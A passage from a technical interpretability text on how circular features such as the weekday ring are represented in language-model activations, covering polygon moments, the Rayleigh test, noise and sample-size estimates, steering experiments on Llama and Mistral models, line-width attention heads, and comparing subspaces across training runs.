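Without labels, the analyst has to find the orientation from the distribution of the points. Let $\theta$ be a point's angle from some chosen direction. As on the circle, turning the polygon by one step multiplies its $k$th harmonic, $E[e^{ik\theta}]$, by $e^{2\pi i k/n}$. But the turn only moves points onto other points, so the harmonic stays the same. It must therefore be zero unless $k$ is a multiple of $n$.

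An (2026) proves in *Gauss–Chebyshev Quadrature, S¹-Designs, and the Planar Minkowski Inverse Problem* that every polynomial in the two coordinates of degree below $n$ has the same average over the vertices of a regular $n$-gon as over the whole circle. The first exception is $\cos n\theta$, which averages zero over the circle and one over the vertices when one of them is at $\theta = 0$.

Projecting the points onto the chosen direction gives the coordinate $y = \cos\theta$. Its moments are

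$$E[y^m] = \frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\,E\left[e^{i(m-2k)\theta}\right]$$

If $m$ is below $n$, only the term with $m = 2k$ survives, and it has the same value in every direction. At $m = n$, the first and last terms survive as well:

$$E[y^n] = C_n + 2^{1-n}\cos n\varphi$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle between the chosen direction and any of the points, and $C_n$ is the circle's value, which is zero for odd $n$ and $\binom{n}{n/2}/2^n$ for even $n$.

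| Points | Lowest moment that depends on direction | Its range | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3rd | 0 ± 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4th | 0.375 ± 0.125 | 1 to 2 |
| 5 | 5th | 0 ± 0.0625 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 7th | 0 ± 0.0156 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 12th | 0.2256 ± 0.0005 | 1.5 |

The variation is 1/64 for seven points because the seventh power of a cosine contains very little of the seventh harmonic:

$$\cos^7\theta = \tfrac{1}{64}\left(\cos 7\theta + 7\cos 5\theta + 21\cos 3\theta + 35\cos\theta\right)$$

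The other three terms average zero on the polygon, but in a finite sample they add noise.

According to *The spanning number and the independence number of a subset* (2024), a regular polygon with $n$ vertices matches the circle's moments up to order $n - 1$, and no $n$ points on a circle match them all up to order $n$. Rotating seven equally likely, evenly spaced points therefore leaves their moments unchanged up to order 6, and no other arrangement of seven equally likely points extends this to a higher order.

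### Why fourth-order methods cannot see the orientation

For $n \geq 5$, the second and fourth moments are 1/2 and 3/8 in every direction, so the kurtosis is always $0.375/0.25 = 1.5$. Varimax and kurtosis-based ICA therefore give every frame the same score, as they do on a continuous circle. They could find axes for the square only because it has four points. The search for mean independence also fails, because the fourth cumulants it sets to zero are already zero in every frame.

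Other criteria can do better, because ICA does not have to rely on moments, as *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out. The coordinates of a heptagon's points are dependent in every frame, but the amount of dependence varies. In most frames each coordinate takes seven different values and determines the other, so their mutual information is 2.81 bits. If an axis passes through a point, the other six points coincide in pairs along it, and the mutual information falls to 1.95 bits. A criterion based on exact entropies would therefore put an axis through one of the days, but wouldn't determine which one. Even moderate noise would blur these coincidences.

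When the number of points is odd, ignoring the sign of the coordinate makes the search even harder. A heptagon's even moments are the same in every direction up to order 12, and the 14th varies by only 0.0001.

A kurtosis of 1.5 in every direction does not show that the points are evenly spaced, either. The twelve vertices of a regular pentagon and a regular heptagon on the same circle also have this kurtosis, whatever the angle between the two polygons. *The spanning number and the independence number of a subset* cites a result by Hong which implies that, for any number of points from 11 up, infinitely many other uneven arrangements have it.

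### Finding the orientation without labels

If the points form tight clusters, an ordinary clustering algorithm recovers them, and the centre of each cluster gives its direction. This works even when the clusters are unevenly spaced, but not when they overlap.

The Rayleigh test can use weaker evidence. It treats each angle as an arrow of length one and measures the length $\bar R$ of the average arrow. If $N$ independent angles are uniform around the circle, the probability of an average arrow at least this long is about $e^{-N\bar R^2}$.

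The test does not detect a polygon when applied directly, because evenly spaced arrows cancel. *Grouped circular data in biology* explains that the average arrow is then close to zero, as it is for uniform data. Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper (2018), in *Circular data in biology*, describe a standard remedy of multiplying every angle by the number of clusters before applying the test. For seven clusters, this turns each step of 51.4 degrees into a full turn, so all seven land on the same angle. Dividing the average arrow's angle by seven then gives the polygon's orientation, up to a multiple of 51.4 degrees.

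In simulations with two to six clusters, Landler and colleagues found this test the most powerful of those they compared when the clusters were evenly spaced. Its power fell as the number of clusters grew. They say the test requires the analyst to have the right number of clusters, and the clusters to be evenly spaced and each symmetric about its centre.

The analyst also has to choose the number before looking at the data. An analyst who instead tries every number from 1 to 12 should divide the significance threshold by 12, which raises the required sample size by about a third when the original threshold is $p = 0.001$.

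A significant result could come from one cluster as well as from seven, because multiplying the angles by seven gives a single cluster the same average arrow as seven evenly spaced, equally tight clusters. The analyst should also check harmonics 1 to 6, which are all zero for a regular heptagon with equal frequencies but not for a single cluster.

### How much noise the test can tolerate

Suppose that each activation is its day's point plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction of the plane. The scatter $s$, meaning the root-mean-square distance from the point, is then $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The expected length of the average arrow is the $n$th harmonic of a single cluster. Mardia and Miranda de Sá (2026), in *The projected isotropic normal distribution with applications in neuroscience*, derive a formula for it in their work on the phases of brain recordings. With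 distances in ring radii and $\gamma = 1/(2s^2)$, it is

$$\rho_n = \sqrt{\frac{\pi\gamma}{2}}\;e^{-\gamma}\left[I_{(n-1)/2}(\gamma) + I_{(n+1)/2}(\gamma)\right]$$

where $I_p$ is the modified Bessel function of the first kind, available in standard numerical software. An average arrow of this length reaches $p = 0.001$ when $N\rho_n^2 = \ln 1000 \approx 6.91$.

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured a scatter of 0.65 for weekdays before removing shifts shared by all seven days, and 0.23 after. The table uses both values.

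| Points | Harmonic at $s = 0.23$ | Activations needed | Harmonic at $s = 0.65$ | Activations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 11 | 0.20 | 170 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 26 | 0.018 | 21,000 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 300 | 0.00009 | 800 million |

The approximation behind these numbers works even for small samples. For 12 angles and a 5% threshold, Mardia and Miranda de Sá compare its critical value of 0.25 for $\bar R^2$ with the exact value of 0.244. However, the test reaches the threshold only about half the time at the sample sizes in the table. A 90% chance with seven points and a scatter of 0.65 requires roughly 36,000 activations. These must be independent, so activations from the same document count for less.

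At a scatter of 0.23, fewer than 1% of activations lie closer to another day than to their own, and clustering works well. At 0.65, about a third do, and the density along the ring rises and falls by only 1.5%, so a plot of the points would show no sign of seven clusters.

The number of samples needed rises so steeply with the noise because the lowest informative moment has such a high order. The noisy polygon is a small case of multireference alignment, in which the signal is a point in the plane and the unknown shifts are turns by multiples of $360°/n$. *Orbit recovery for spherical functions* (2025) gives the general rule that, under heavy noise, the number of samples must grow faster than $\sigma^{2d}$, where $d$ is the order of the lowest moment that identifies the signal up to these shifts. For seven points $d$ is 7, so doubling the noise eventually multiplies the number of samples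 needed by $2^{14} = 16{,}384$. The formula above approaches this factor, and doubling the scatter from 0.65 to 1.3 already multiplies the number by about 4,000.

With labels, the analyst needs far fewer activations, because each one can be turned back by its day's known number of steps and the results averaged. At a scatter of 0.65, about 140 labelled activations determine the orientation to within about 2 degrees, roughly the precision that the Rayleigh test gives with 21,000 unlabelled ones. For weekdays the text supplies the labels, so the unlabelled methods matter mainly for blocks whose concept the analyst hasn't identified yet.

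Further harmonics in the block can also help. Suppose a second plane holds the third harmonic of the same seven points, so that a point at $w_1 = e^{i\theta}$ in the first plane is at $w_3 = e^{3i\theta}$ in the second. The product $w_1 w_3^2 = e^{7i\theta}$ is then the same for all seven points but averages zero on a continuous curve. Third moments are therefore enough to distinguish the two cases, and the number of samples needed under heavy noise grows like $\sigma^6$ instead of $\sigma^{14}$.

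### Directions that are active together

All of this assumes that only one day is active at a time. A block could instead contain separate features that lie along evenly spaced lines and all contribute to the same activation. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies this case without noise, for independent sources with a known distribution, where only the common rotation of the lines is unknown.

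With ten sources, the lines are 18 degrees apart. The kurtosis is 3.6 in every direction, so the data are clearly not Gaussian, but no cumulant below order 20 depends on the rotation. The full distribution determines the rotation up to a multiple of 18 degrees, but the analyst needs at least 60 million observations to guarantee an error below 4.5 degrees with 75% probability. A random guess would achieve that accuracy half the time. The required number of observations grows exponentially with the number of lines.

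On a noiseless polygon, a single activation is enough to determine the polygon's orientation, because it lies exactly on one of the points. But when ten sources are added together, their sum is nearly the same whichever way the lines point.

Xiao and colleagues' estimator gives more weight to observations at informative distances from the centre. Weighting by distance also helps with a noisy heptagon, because noise disturbs the angle less for points further out. The best weight for an activation at distance $r$ is $I_7(r/\sigma^2)/I_0(r/\sigma^2)$. At a scatter of 0.65, this weighting reduces the number of activations needed from 21,000 to about 9,600.

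### Unequal frequencies

Real text does not mention all days equally often. Suppose that Sunday is twice as frequent as each of the other days, and put it at 0 degrees. Sunday then has probability 2/8 and every other day 1/8. The seven squared first coordinates add up to 3.5, as do the seven squared second coordinates, and the extra Sunday adds 1 to the first sum and nothing to the second. The mean is (1/8, 0), so the variances after centring are

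$$\frac{3.5 + 1}{8} - \frac{1}{64} = 0.547 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3.5}{8} = 0.4375$$

The first principal axis now passes through Sunday, and every analyst with enough data will find it there. Its direction reflects only how often the word "Sunday" occurs, because the positions of the seven days have not changed.

Other frequencies produce other axes from the same heptagon:

| Frequencies | Variance along the named direction | Variance across it | First principal axis |
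|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | Arbitrary |
| Sunday doubled | 0.547 along Sunday | 0.4375 | Through Sunday |
| Sunday halved | 0.456 along Sunday | 0.538 | Perpendicular to Sunday |
| Saturday and Sunday doubled | 0.529 along the weekend's midpoint | 0.431 | Through the weekend's midpoint |
| Saturday and Sunday halved | 0.425 along the weekend's midpoint | 0.552 | Perpendicular to the weekend's midpoint |

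In the fourth row, the first principal axis is the "weekend" axis from the earlier example. It would be stable across samples of a corpus with many mentions of weekends. In a corpus of business news with few such mentions, the first axis would instead separate Sunday, Monday and Tuesday from Thursday, Friday and Saturday. An analyst might well call it "start of the week against end of the week".

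If the days are labelled or the clusters are clear, the remedy is to average each day's activations first and give the seven averages equal weight. A regular heptagon then has equal variance in every direction in its plane again, so the principal axes are arbitrary, as they should be.

Multiplying the angles by seven brings all seven clusters to the same angle, so the Rayleigh test on the multiplied angles does not depend on how often each day occurs. It does depend on the point from which the angles are measured. If Sunday occurs twice as often as each other day, measuring from the mean of the data instead of the circle's centre shortens the average arrow from 1 to 0.84, even without noise.

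Uneven spacing can also create an axis. Xiao and colleagues point out that the covariance carries information about the rotation once their lines are unevenly spaced, and the same is true of a polygon. Suppose all days are equally frequent but Sunday sits 5 degrees closer to Monday than even spacing would put it. The variances become 0.512 and 0.488, and the first principal axis lies 47.5 degrees from Sunday's original position, only 4 degrees from Monday, although Monday has not moved. With 100,000 noiseless activations, the axis would typically vary by less than 3 degrees between samples, so it would pass a split-half check, and an analyst could easily mistake it for a Monday axis.

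## What experiments on the weekday circle show

Seven evenly spaced points look the same after any of the heptagon's 14 symmetries (seven rotations and seven reflections), but later layers may still respond differently to positions that these symmetries exchange. An experimenter can test this by writing a chosen position into the activation, running the rest of the network and recording the output. This could reveal a preferred direction (an axis that later layers use on its own), a preferred set of points (where the network responds differently than it does in between) or a preferred phase (one point that later layers treat as the start of the cycle).

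### Testing whether the plane splits

Engels and colleagues began with a statistical test. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates gives two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions. One is independence, $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, for which their example is latitude and longitude. The other is that the feature is a mixture,

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

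where $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b = 0$ and the two terms never overlap. Their example is the breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed and only one active at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition.

Noisy activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations $R$:

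$$S = \min_{R}\, I(a;b)$$

In a plane, they try 1,000 angles and estimate the mutual information at each from counts on a 40 × 40 grid. The mixture index is the largest share of the points $f$ that fits inside a thin straight band:

$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

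The mixture index is about 0.22 for an ideal continuous circle and 0.5 for a square. For a noiseless heptagon it is 2/7, or about 0.29, because a line can pass through two of the seven points. Under a literal reading of the mixture formula, even the heptagon would be reducible, since a line through two corners separates them from the other five. On the graded index, the heptagon is much closer to the circle than to the square.

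Both indices are extreme values over all frames, so they don't depend on the analyst's starting frame. The search for $S$ also returns an angle, but it does so even when the block has no preferred basis, as the earlier searches for axes did. A high $S$ is evidence against a preferred direction, or at least against one that carries an independent part of the feature.

Engels and colleagues looked for candidates in GPT-2 small by sorting about 25,000 sparse autoencoder directions into 1,000 clusters and ranking the clusters by $S(1 - M_\epsilon)$. The weekday cluster ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The weekday ring lies in the cluster's second and third principal components. The first component tracks the feature's intensity, which also sets the ring's radius, so the shape resembles a cone. The cone's axis is a meaningful direction in this three-dimensional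 subspace, even if the plane perpendicular to it contains no meaningful direction.

In the language model Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters by hand. They again found rings for the days and months, but no other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible feature. They list as a limitation that their definition is purely statistical and involves no interventions.

### Replacing one day with another

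Engels and colleagues tested whether networks use these rings by asking questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both rings but answered 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a ring in the activations doesn't guarantee that a network can calculate with it.

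Engels and colleagues intervened on activations at the token that names the starting day. They fitted a linear map $P$ from the top five principal components of these activations to a plane, with the days placed on the unit circle at multiples of 360°/7. To replace Monday with Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point in the plane and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a Thursday prompt. The plane therefore contains nearly all the information about the day that later layers use for this task.

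They scored each intervention by logits, the raw scores the network gives to possible next tokens. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, intervening on the fitted plane left the original answer's logit 2.58 below the new answer's on average. The plane they found by clustering autoencoder directions did almost as well, with a difference of 2.01. When they applied the layer-8 planes at layer 6, the fitted plane left the two logits about equal, while the autoencoder plane still left the new answer's logit 2.32 higher.

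This experiment cannot reveal a preferred phase. The fit needs a zero point, but suppose the experimenter turns the target circle by any rotation $Q$. The best map becomes $QP$, and the vector written into the activation for a target point $c$ stays the same:

$$(QP)^{+}\,Qc = P^{+}Q^\top Q c = P^{+}c$$

Here $P^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which converts a point on the circle back into an activation. The interventions and results would be identical whether Monday were at 0 or 40 degrees.

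Engels and colleagues also wrote positions off the ring into layer 5 of Mistral 7B, at 100 angles and up to two radii from the centre. They conclude from the top-scoring answers that the angle encodes the day. But the top answer is always one of seven days, so the plane divides into regions whether the code is continuous or discrete.

In the rings that Engels and colleagues found, the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. To test for continuity, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early version lay closer to Sunday and the late version closer to Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the ring represents time as continuous, but they did not test whether the shifts affect the output.

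### Steering along a fitted ring

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama 3.1 8B through the positions between days. They averaged the layer-28 activations for questions with the same answer, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages in calendar order. The model's output probabilities also form a ring, because most of the probability not assigned to the correct day goes to the neighbouring days.

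For every pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with 50 successive points on a path from one to the other. Along the fitted curve, the probability moved smoothly through the days in between. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle of some paths unrelated tokens became more probable than every day near the path. They also measured how far the outputs were from those the model produces without intervention, and the average was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the straight line.

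They also worked backwards, choosing a natural sequence of output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths matched the fitted curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. This is good evidence that the ring's shape affects the output.

The evidence for meaningful positions between the days is weaker. Because the curve passes through the seven averages in calendar order, the outputs would follow the order of the days even if the points between them meant nothing. Wurgaft and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances along the output curve, but this covers only the 21 pairs of averages and none of the positions in between.

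The correlation was 0.89 with straight-line distances between activations. On a flat, regular heptagon, straight-line distances and distances along the ring correlate at 0.99, so the lower figure suggests the layer-28 averages are unevenly spaced or bend out of a plane.

Rotating the basis preserves order and distance, so none of this supports a preferred direction or phase. The smooth transitions seem to be evidence against a preferred set of points, but layer 28 is only four layers from the output. Wurgaft and colleagues also note that the possible answers in their tasks are the days themselves, so the structure of the concept is directly visible in the output.

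### Circular days, base-10 sums

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B calculates with days and months by adding numbers in base 10 and converting the sum back into a day or month. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then turns 14 into February. It does not rotate the ring of days, although turning the ring by three steps would be the natural way to add three days. Such a rotation would have no preferred phase, because it would treat every starting day alike.

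To locate the calculation, the researchers searched for small subspaces whose contents they could copy from one prompt into another with a predictable effect on the answer. At the last token, up to just before the layer-18 MLP (the block of neurons in that layer), they could change the starting day and the number of days separately, with over 95% success. After that MLP, they could no longer change the inputs cleanly, but they could change the answer. The weekday ring was present at the day's own token throughout but did not appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, so the addition happens before the answer is represented on a ring.

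The most direct evidence came from copying the model's internal state from one task into another. When Feucht and colleagues copied the layer-18 state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". It gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for days, months and hours. When they copied the state from a month question into a plain addition, the model output the sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never output a month.

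This is compatible with the results Engels and colleagues got by moving points on the ring. Their intervention shows that later layers use the plane to get the day the question starts from, and a network can read that day from a ring and look up its number without rotating the ring. The two studies used slightly different models (Llama 3 and Llama 3.1), and Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts the sum back into a day.

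The conversion gives the cycle a preferred phase. Feucht and colleagues inferred from other experiments that the numbering starts with Monday as 1. Tuesday plus five days is then 7, which converts directly to Sunday, but Wednesday plus five is 8, which has to wrap around to Monday. Rotating the heptagon by one day turns the first question into the second, but the second needs this extra step.

The model's accuracy fits this account, though more clearly for months than for days:

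| Sum before wrapping | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| At most one cycle | 20 of 21 (95%) | 66 of 66 (100%) |
| Between one and two cycles | 43 of 49 (88%) | 98 of 144 (68%) |
| More than two cycles | 7 of 28 (25%) | 24 of 78 (31%) |

Questions with larger sums also tend to involve adding more days or months, which could make them harder for other reasons. The pattern remains among month questions that add no more than 12 months, where all 26 errors are on questions whose answer passes December. For weekdays, the difference between 95% and 88% could easily be chance, so the main evidence for Monday as the starting point comes from the swapping experiments.

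The phase is a property of the numbers at the last token and does not pick out an axis in the weekday plane. But Feucht and colleagues found preferred directions in the addition. They traced most of the layer-18 MLP's contribution to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. The neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and no group has a period of 7 or 12.

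The two neurons with period 2 write in opposite directions along almost the same line, so this line separates odd sums from even ones and is a meaningful axis that an analyst can name. Without these neurons, the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Several neurons with period 5 write in different directions across a plane, and the sum of their contributions points to the answer. Together they use more than the two directions needed for a basis of the plane.

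Steering along these directions worked for days, months and hours, but Feucht and colleagues had to scale the signal up tenfold. They suggest that these directions alone may not fully override the later computation.

### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the positions between days mean anything to the network. They fitted a ring through the seven weekday averages in the same way as Wurgaft and colleagues, but steered at layer 2, so that almost the whole network still had to process the result. To move a prompt about day $s$ to position $u$ on the ring, they replaced its activation $a$ with

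$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

where $\sigma(u)$ is the point on the fitted ring and $c_s$ is the average for day $s$. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", which do not call for a day as the next word. In these, the seven day names receive about 2% of the next-token probability, compared with 74% in the weekday arithmetic questions. An experiment with the arithmetic questions might find discrete steps just because the answer has to be a day.

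Equal steps around the ring at layer 2 had very unequal effects. The output probabilities and the layer-28 activation changed little near each day and quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother curve. The unevenness grew from layer to layer after the intervention, so at least part of it arises before the network converts its final activation into words.

Gupta and colleagues then measured sensitivity directly, using the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer-28 activation with respect to the layer-2 activation. They computed its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. This norm combines the response to small changes in every direction. The map for Llama 3.1 8B has seven minima, one at each day. They call these low-sensitivity regions spokes because they continue outward beyond the ring.

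The pattern's strength depends on the model and on the direction of the small change. The table gives the ratio of sensitivity between days to sensitivity at the days, measured on the ring itself. Every column except the last uses the everyday sentences.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.22 |
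| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 | 3.56 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Random, perpendicular to the weekday subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Most of the effect is along the ring. In Llama 3.1 8B, the combined norm is only 12% higher between the days than at them, and in GPT-2 XL there is almost no pattern except along the ring. The staircase is therefore much stronger evidence that later layers distinguish seven positions than the map of combined sensitivity is.

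The arithmetic questions help explain the smooth steering that Wurgaft and colleagues found. On these questions, Gupta and colleagues again found steps when they steered the day's token at layer 2, but a smooth change when they steered the answer position at layer 28. These two tests differ in token as well as layer, so they don't isolate the effect of depth. But steering the answer position never succeeded before layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues place the addition. By layer 28, the model has largely determined its answer, and blending two activations there may do little more than blend two sets of output scores.

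Gupta and colleagues conclude that the logits of the seven weekday words contribute substantially to the pattern of seven minima but don't fully explain it. Steering around the ring strongly changes these logits, even in sentences where the words' probability is tiny. When Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output and measured again, the overall signal shrank considerably, but the sevenfold pattern remained. The tokens with the clearest sevenfold pattern were not weekday names, and their output directions were no more similar to those of the weekday names than random tokens' were.

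A second caveat is that low sensitivity may not reliably identify plateaus, the regions where small changes have little effect and where earlier studies found that activations from real text tend to lie. Gupta and colleagues use it as a sign of them, but they say that researchers still need to find out whether it is reliable and what causes the plateaus. The high sensitivity between days might also be specific to their curve, since a different curve through the same seven points would pass through different activations.

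With these reservations, the experiment supports a preferred set of seven directions from the centre of the circle, one for each day. It does not show that any two of them form a preferred basis, or identify a starting day, because the pattern repeats at every day.

### Looking for activations between the days

If the arcs between days on the circle had a meaning, some text should produce activations there. Gupta and colleagues first varied the time of day in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." If the circle were a continuous clock with noon at each day's centre, midnight should fall halfway to the next day. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart in these activations, so changing noon to midnight should shift the activation by 22 to 30 degrees. The largest shift they found was 6.3 degrees.

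The shifts go in the direction Engels and colleagues reported, towards the previous day for early hours and the next day for late ones. However, phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far. Almost all the variation between clock hours (99.8%) lies outside the weekday plane, and the main clock-time axis is at 88 degrees to that plane. Engels and colleagues used Mistral 7B and this test used Llama 3.1 8B, so the results could differ partly because of the model.

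Gupta and colleagues intervened on the model to test whether the small shift matters. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted, counting 625 ways of writing a time. Steering up to halfway towards the neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then made a change of the same size along the difference between "late" and "early" activations, leaving out the part of that difference that runs along the ring. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign of the change. A random change of the same size moved it by less than two minutes.

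The late–early axis is the strongest candidate for a preferred direction in these experiments, because moving along it changes a quantity that an analyst can name in advance, the time of day. But the axis lies almost entirely outside the weekday plane, so an analyst who saw only the small shifts around the ring would have wrongly looked for the time of day in that plane.

A point between Monday and Tuesday might also mean "Monday or Tuesday". The researchers wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days, and recorded the activation at the final full stop. As the preference weakened, activations moved inward along the favoured day's spoke. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed.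 When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations were on that day's spoke, and they moved outward as the preference grew.

Averaging the activations would hide this pattern. If half of them lie near Monday and half near Wednesday, their mean falls near Tuesday, where there may be no activations. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern for pairs of days two or three days apart. For neighbouring days, the two groups are too close together to separate cleanly, so the evidence is weakest for the arcs between neighbouring days, which a continuous ring would need to fill.

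The result also means that the length of the coefficient vector here reflects how definitely the sentence specifies a day, while the angle reflects which day.

For the last test, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts of ordinary text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and analysed the other 32,799. At layer 28, activations for the same day had a scatter of 0.65 ring radii, the value used in the earlier noise calculation. Neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart, so many activations fell between days.

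To find out why, the researchers replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six. The preceding words mostly moved all seven activations together, without rotating them around the ring. After the researchers subtracted each set's average from its seven activations, the activations formed seven distinct clusters with a scatter of 0.23 radii. The arcs had therefore seemed occupied mostly because context shifts every day alike. A single activation's position in the plane is thus a poor guide to its day unless the analyst knows the shift. The experiment does not show whether later layers correct for the shift in the same way.

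One position between days may be meaningful. In the Mistral 7B ring, Engels and colleagues found a separate "weekend" point between Saturday and Sunday, and in the ring of months, "winter" lay between December and January. The FineWeb excerpts all end in the name of a day, so they could not have revealed a weekend point. Gupta and colleagues report a sevenfold pattern of sensitivity in Mistral 7B, not an eightfold one. However, they steered at layer 2, while the weekend point comes from layer 8.

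Adding an eighth point midway between Saturday and Sunday would also reduce the regular heptagon's symmetries to two: the identity and the reflection in the line through the new point and Wednesday. An analyst could then find that line without any labels. The line would be a real property of the data, but still not a separate component of the feature.

Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are especially likely to show discrete states because there are only seven. They leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

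### Comparing angles between two curves

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found attention heads in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku that do rotate one curve onto another. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict when the next word will no longer fit. It represents the number of characters so far in the line on a curve in a six-dimensional subspace, which contains 95% of the variance of the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. At each line break, it represents the line width on a similar curve. The model has to detect when the character count is approaching the line width.

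An attention head compares two activations by multiplying each by a weight matrix and taking the dot product. In a simplified version with one circle, let $u(t) = (\cos\omega t, \sin\omega t)$ be the position for the number $t$. If the head's weights turn the line-width circle back by $\omega\epsilon$, the score for a width $k$ and a count $i$ is

$$\left(R_{-\omega\epsilon}\,u(k)\right)\cdot u(i) = \cos\omega(k - i - \epsilon)$$

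The score is highest when $\epsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. With an offset of 5, for example, character 45 of a 50-character line and character 75 of an 80-character line get the same score. The score depends only on the relative angle, so adding the same amount to $k$ and $i$ doesn't change it, and the calculation needs no preferred phase or direction on either circle.

On a curve with several harmonics, the head can rotate the plane of harmonic $m$ by $m$ times the angle, as in the earlier two-harmonic curve. The score is then a weighted sum of cosines, which can have a sharper peak than a single cosine. Gurnee and colleagues note that this would not work for most strongly curved shapes, because no linear map moves every point of such a shape along the shape itself.

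The first head that Gurnee and colleagues studied can't distinguish every count of remaining characters alone, since it gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 do. The model combines several heads with different offsets, and their summed output traces an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found the offsets by passing directions for each character count and each line width through the heads' weights. A randomly chosen head from the same layer did not align the count and width curves. They also replaced the activation in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different character count, which changed whether the model broke the line.

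Although the heads use only differences, the line-count curve has a fixed start at the beginning of a line, and its features cover wider ranges as the count grows. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, and the authors suggest that the start of the line anchors them. A closed ring has no such starting point. When Engels and colleagues trained small sparse autoencoders on an evenly filled circle, the learned directions spread out around it with no natural choice of position.

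The comparison between two blocks can therefore be meaningful even when neither has a preferred frame. If we rotate the frame of the count subspace by $Q_1$ and that of the width subspace by $Q_2$, the matrix $M$ that the head uses to compare them becomes $Q_1 M Q_2^\top$. Its entries change, but every score stays the same, so the score still peaks at the same number of remaining characters.

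## Comparing blocks across training runs and reporting what is real

Featurizers initialized with different random seeds rarely return the same numbers for the same feature. Sometimes the runs have learned the same block in different frames, and sometimes they have learned different subspaces. An analyst can tell these cases apart by comparing the subspaces first, then the frames, and finally the coordinates.

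### Subspaces before coordinates

Suppose two runs return blocks with orthonormal frames $V_1$ and $V_2$. The projectors $P_1 = V_1V_1^\top$ and $P_2 = V_2V_2^\top$ don't depend on the choice of frame, so they are equal exactly when the subspaces are the same.

If they differ, principal angles measure by how much. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one block and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Their cosines are the singular values of $V_1^\top V_2$. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) averages the squared cosines into one score, which for two blocks of dimension $k$ is

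$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{Tr}(P_1P_2)$$

The overlap is 1 for identical blocks and 0 for perpendicular ones. Values in between are ambiguous. For example, two planes that share a line and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5, and so do two planes whose principal angles are both 45 degrees. Listing the principal angles is better because it distinguishes such cases.

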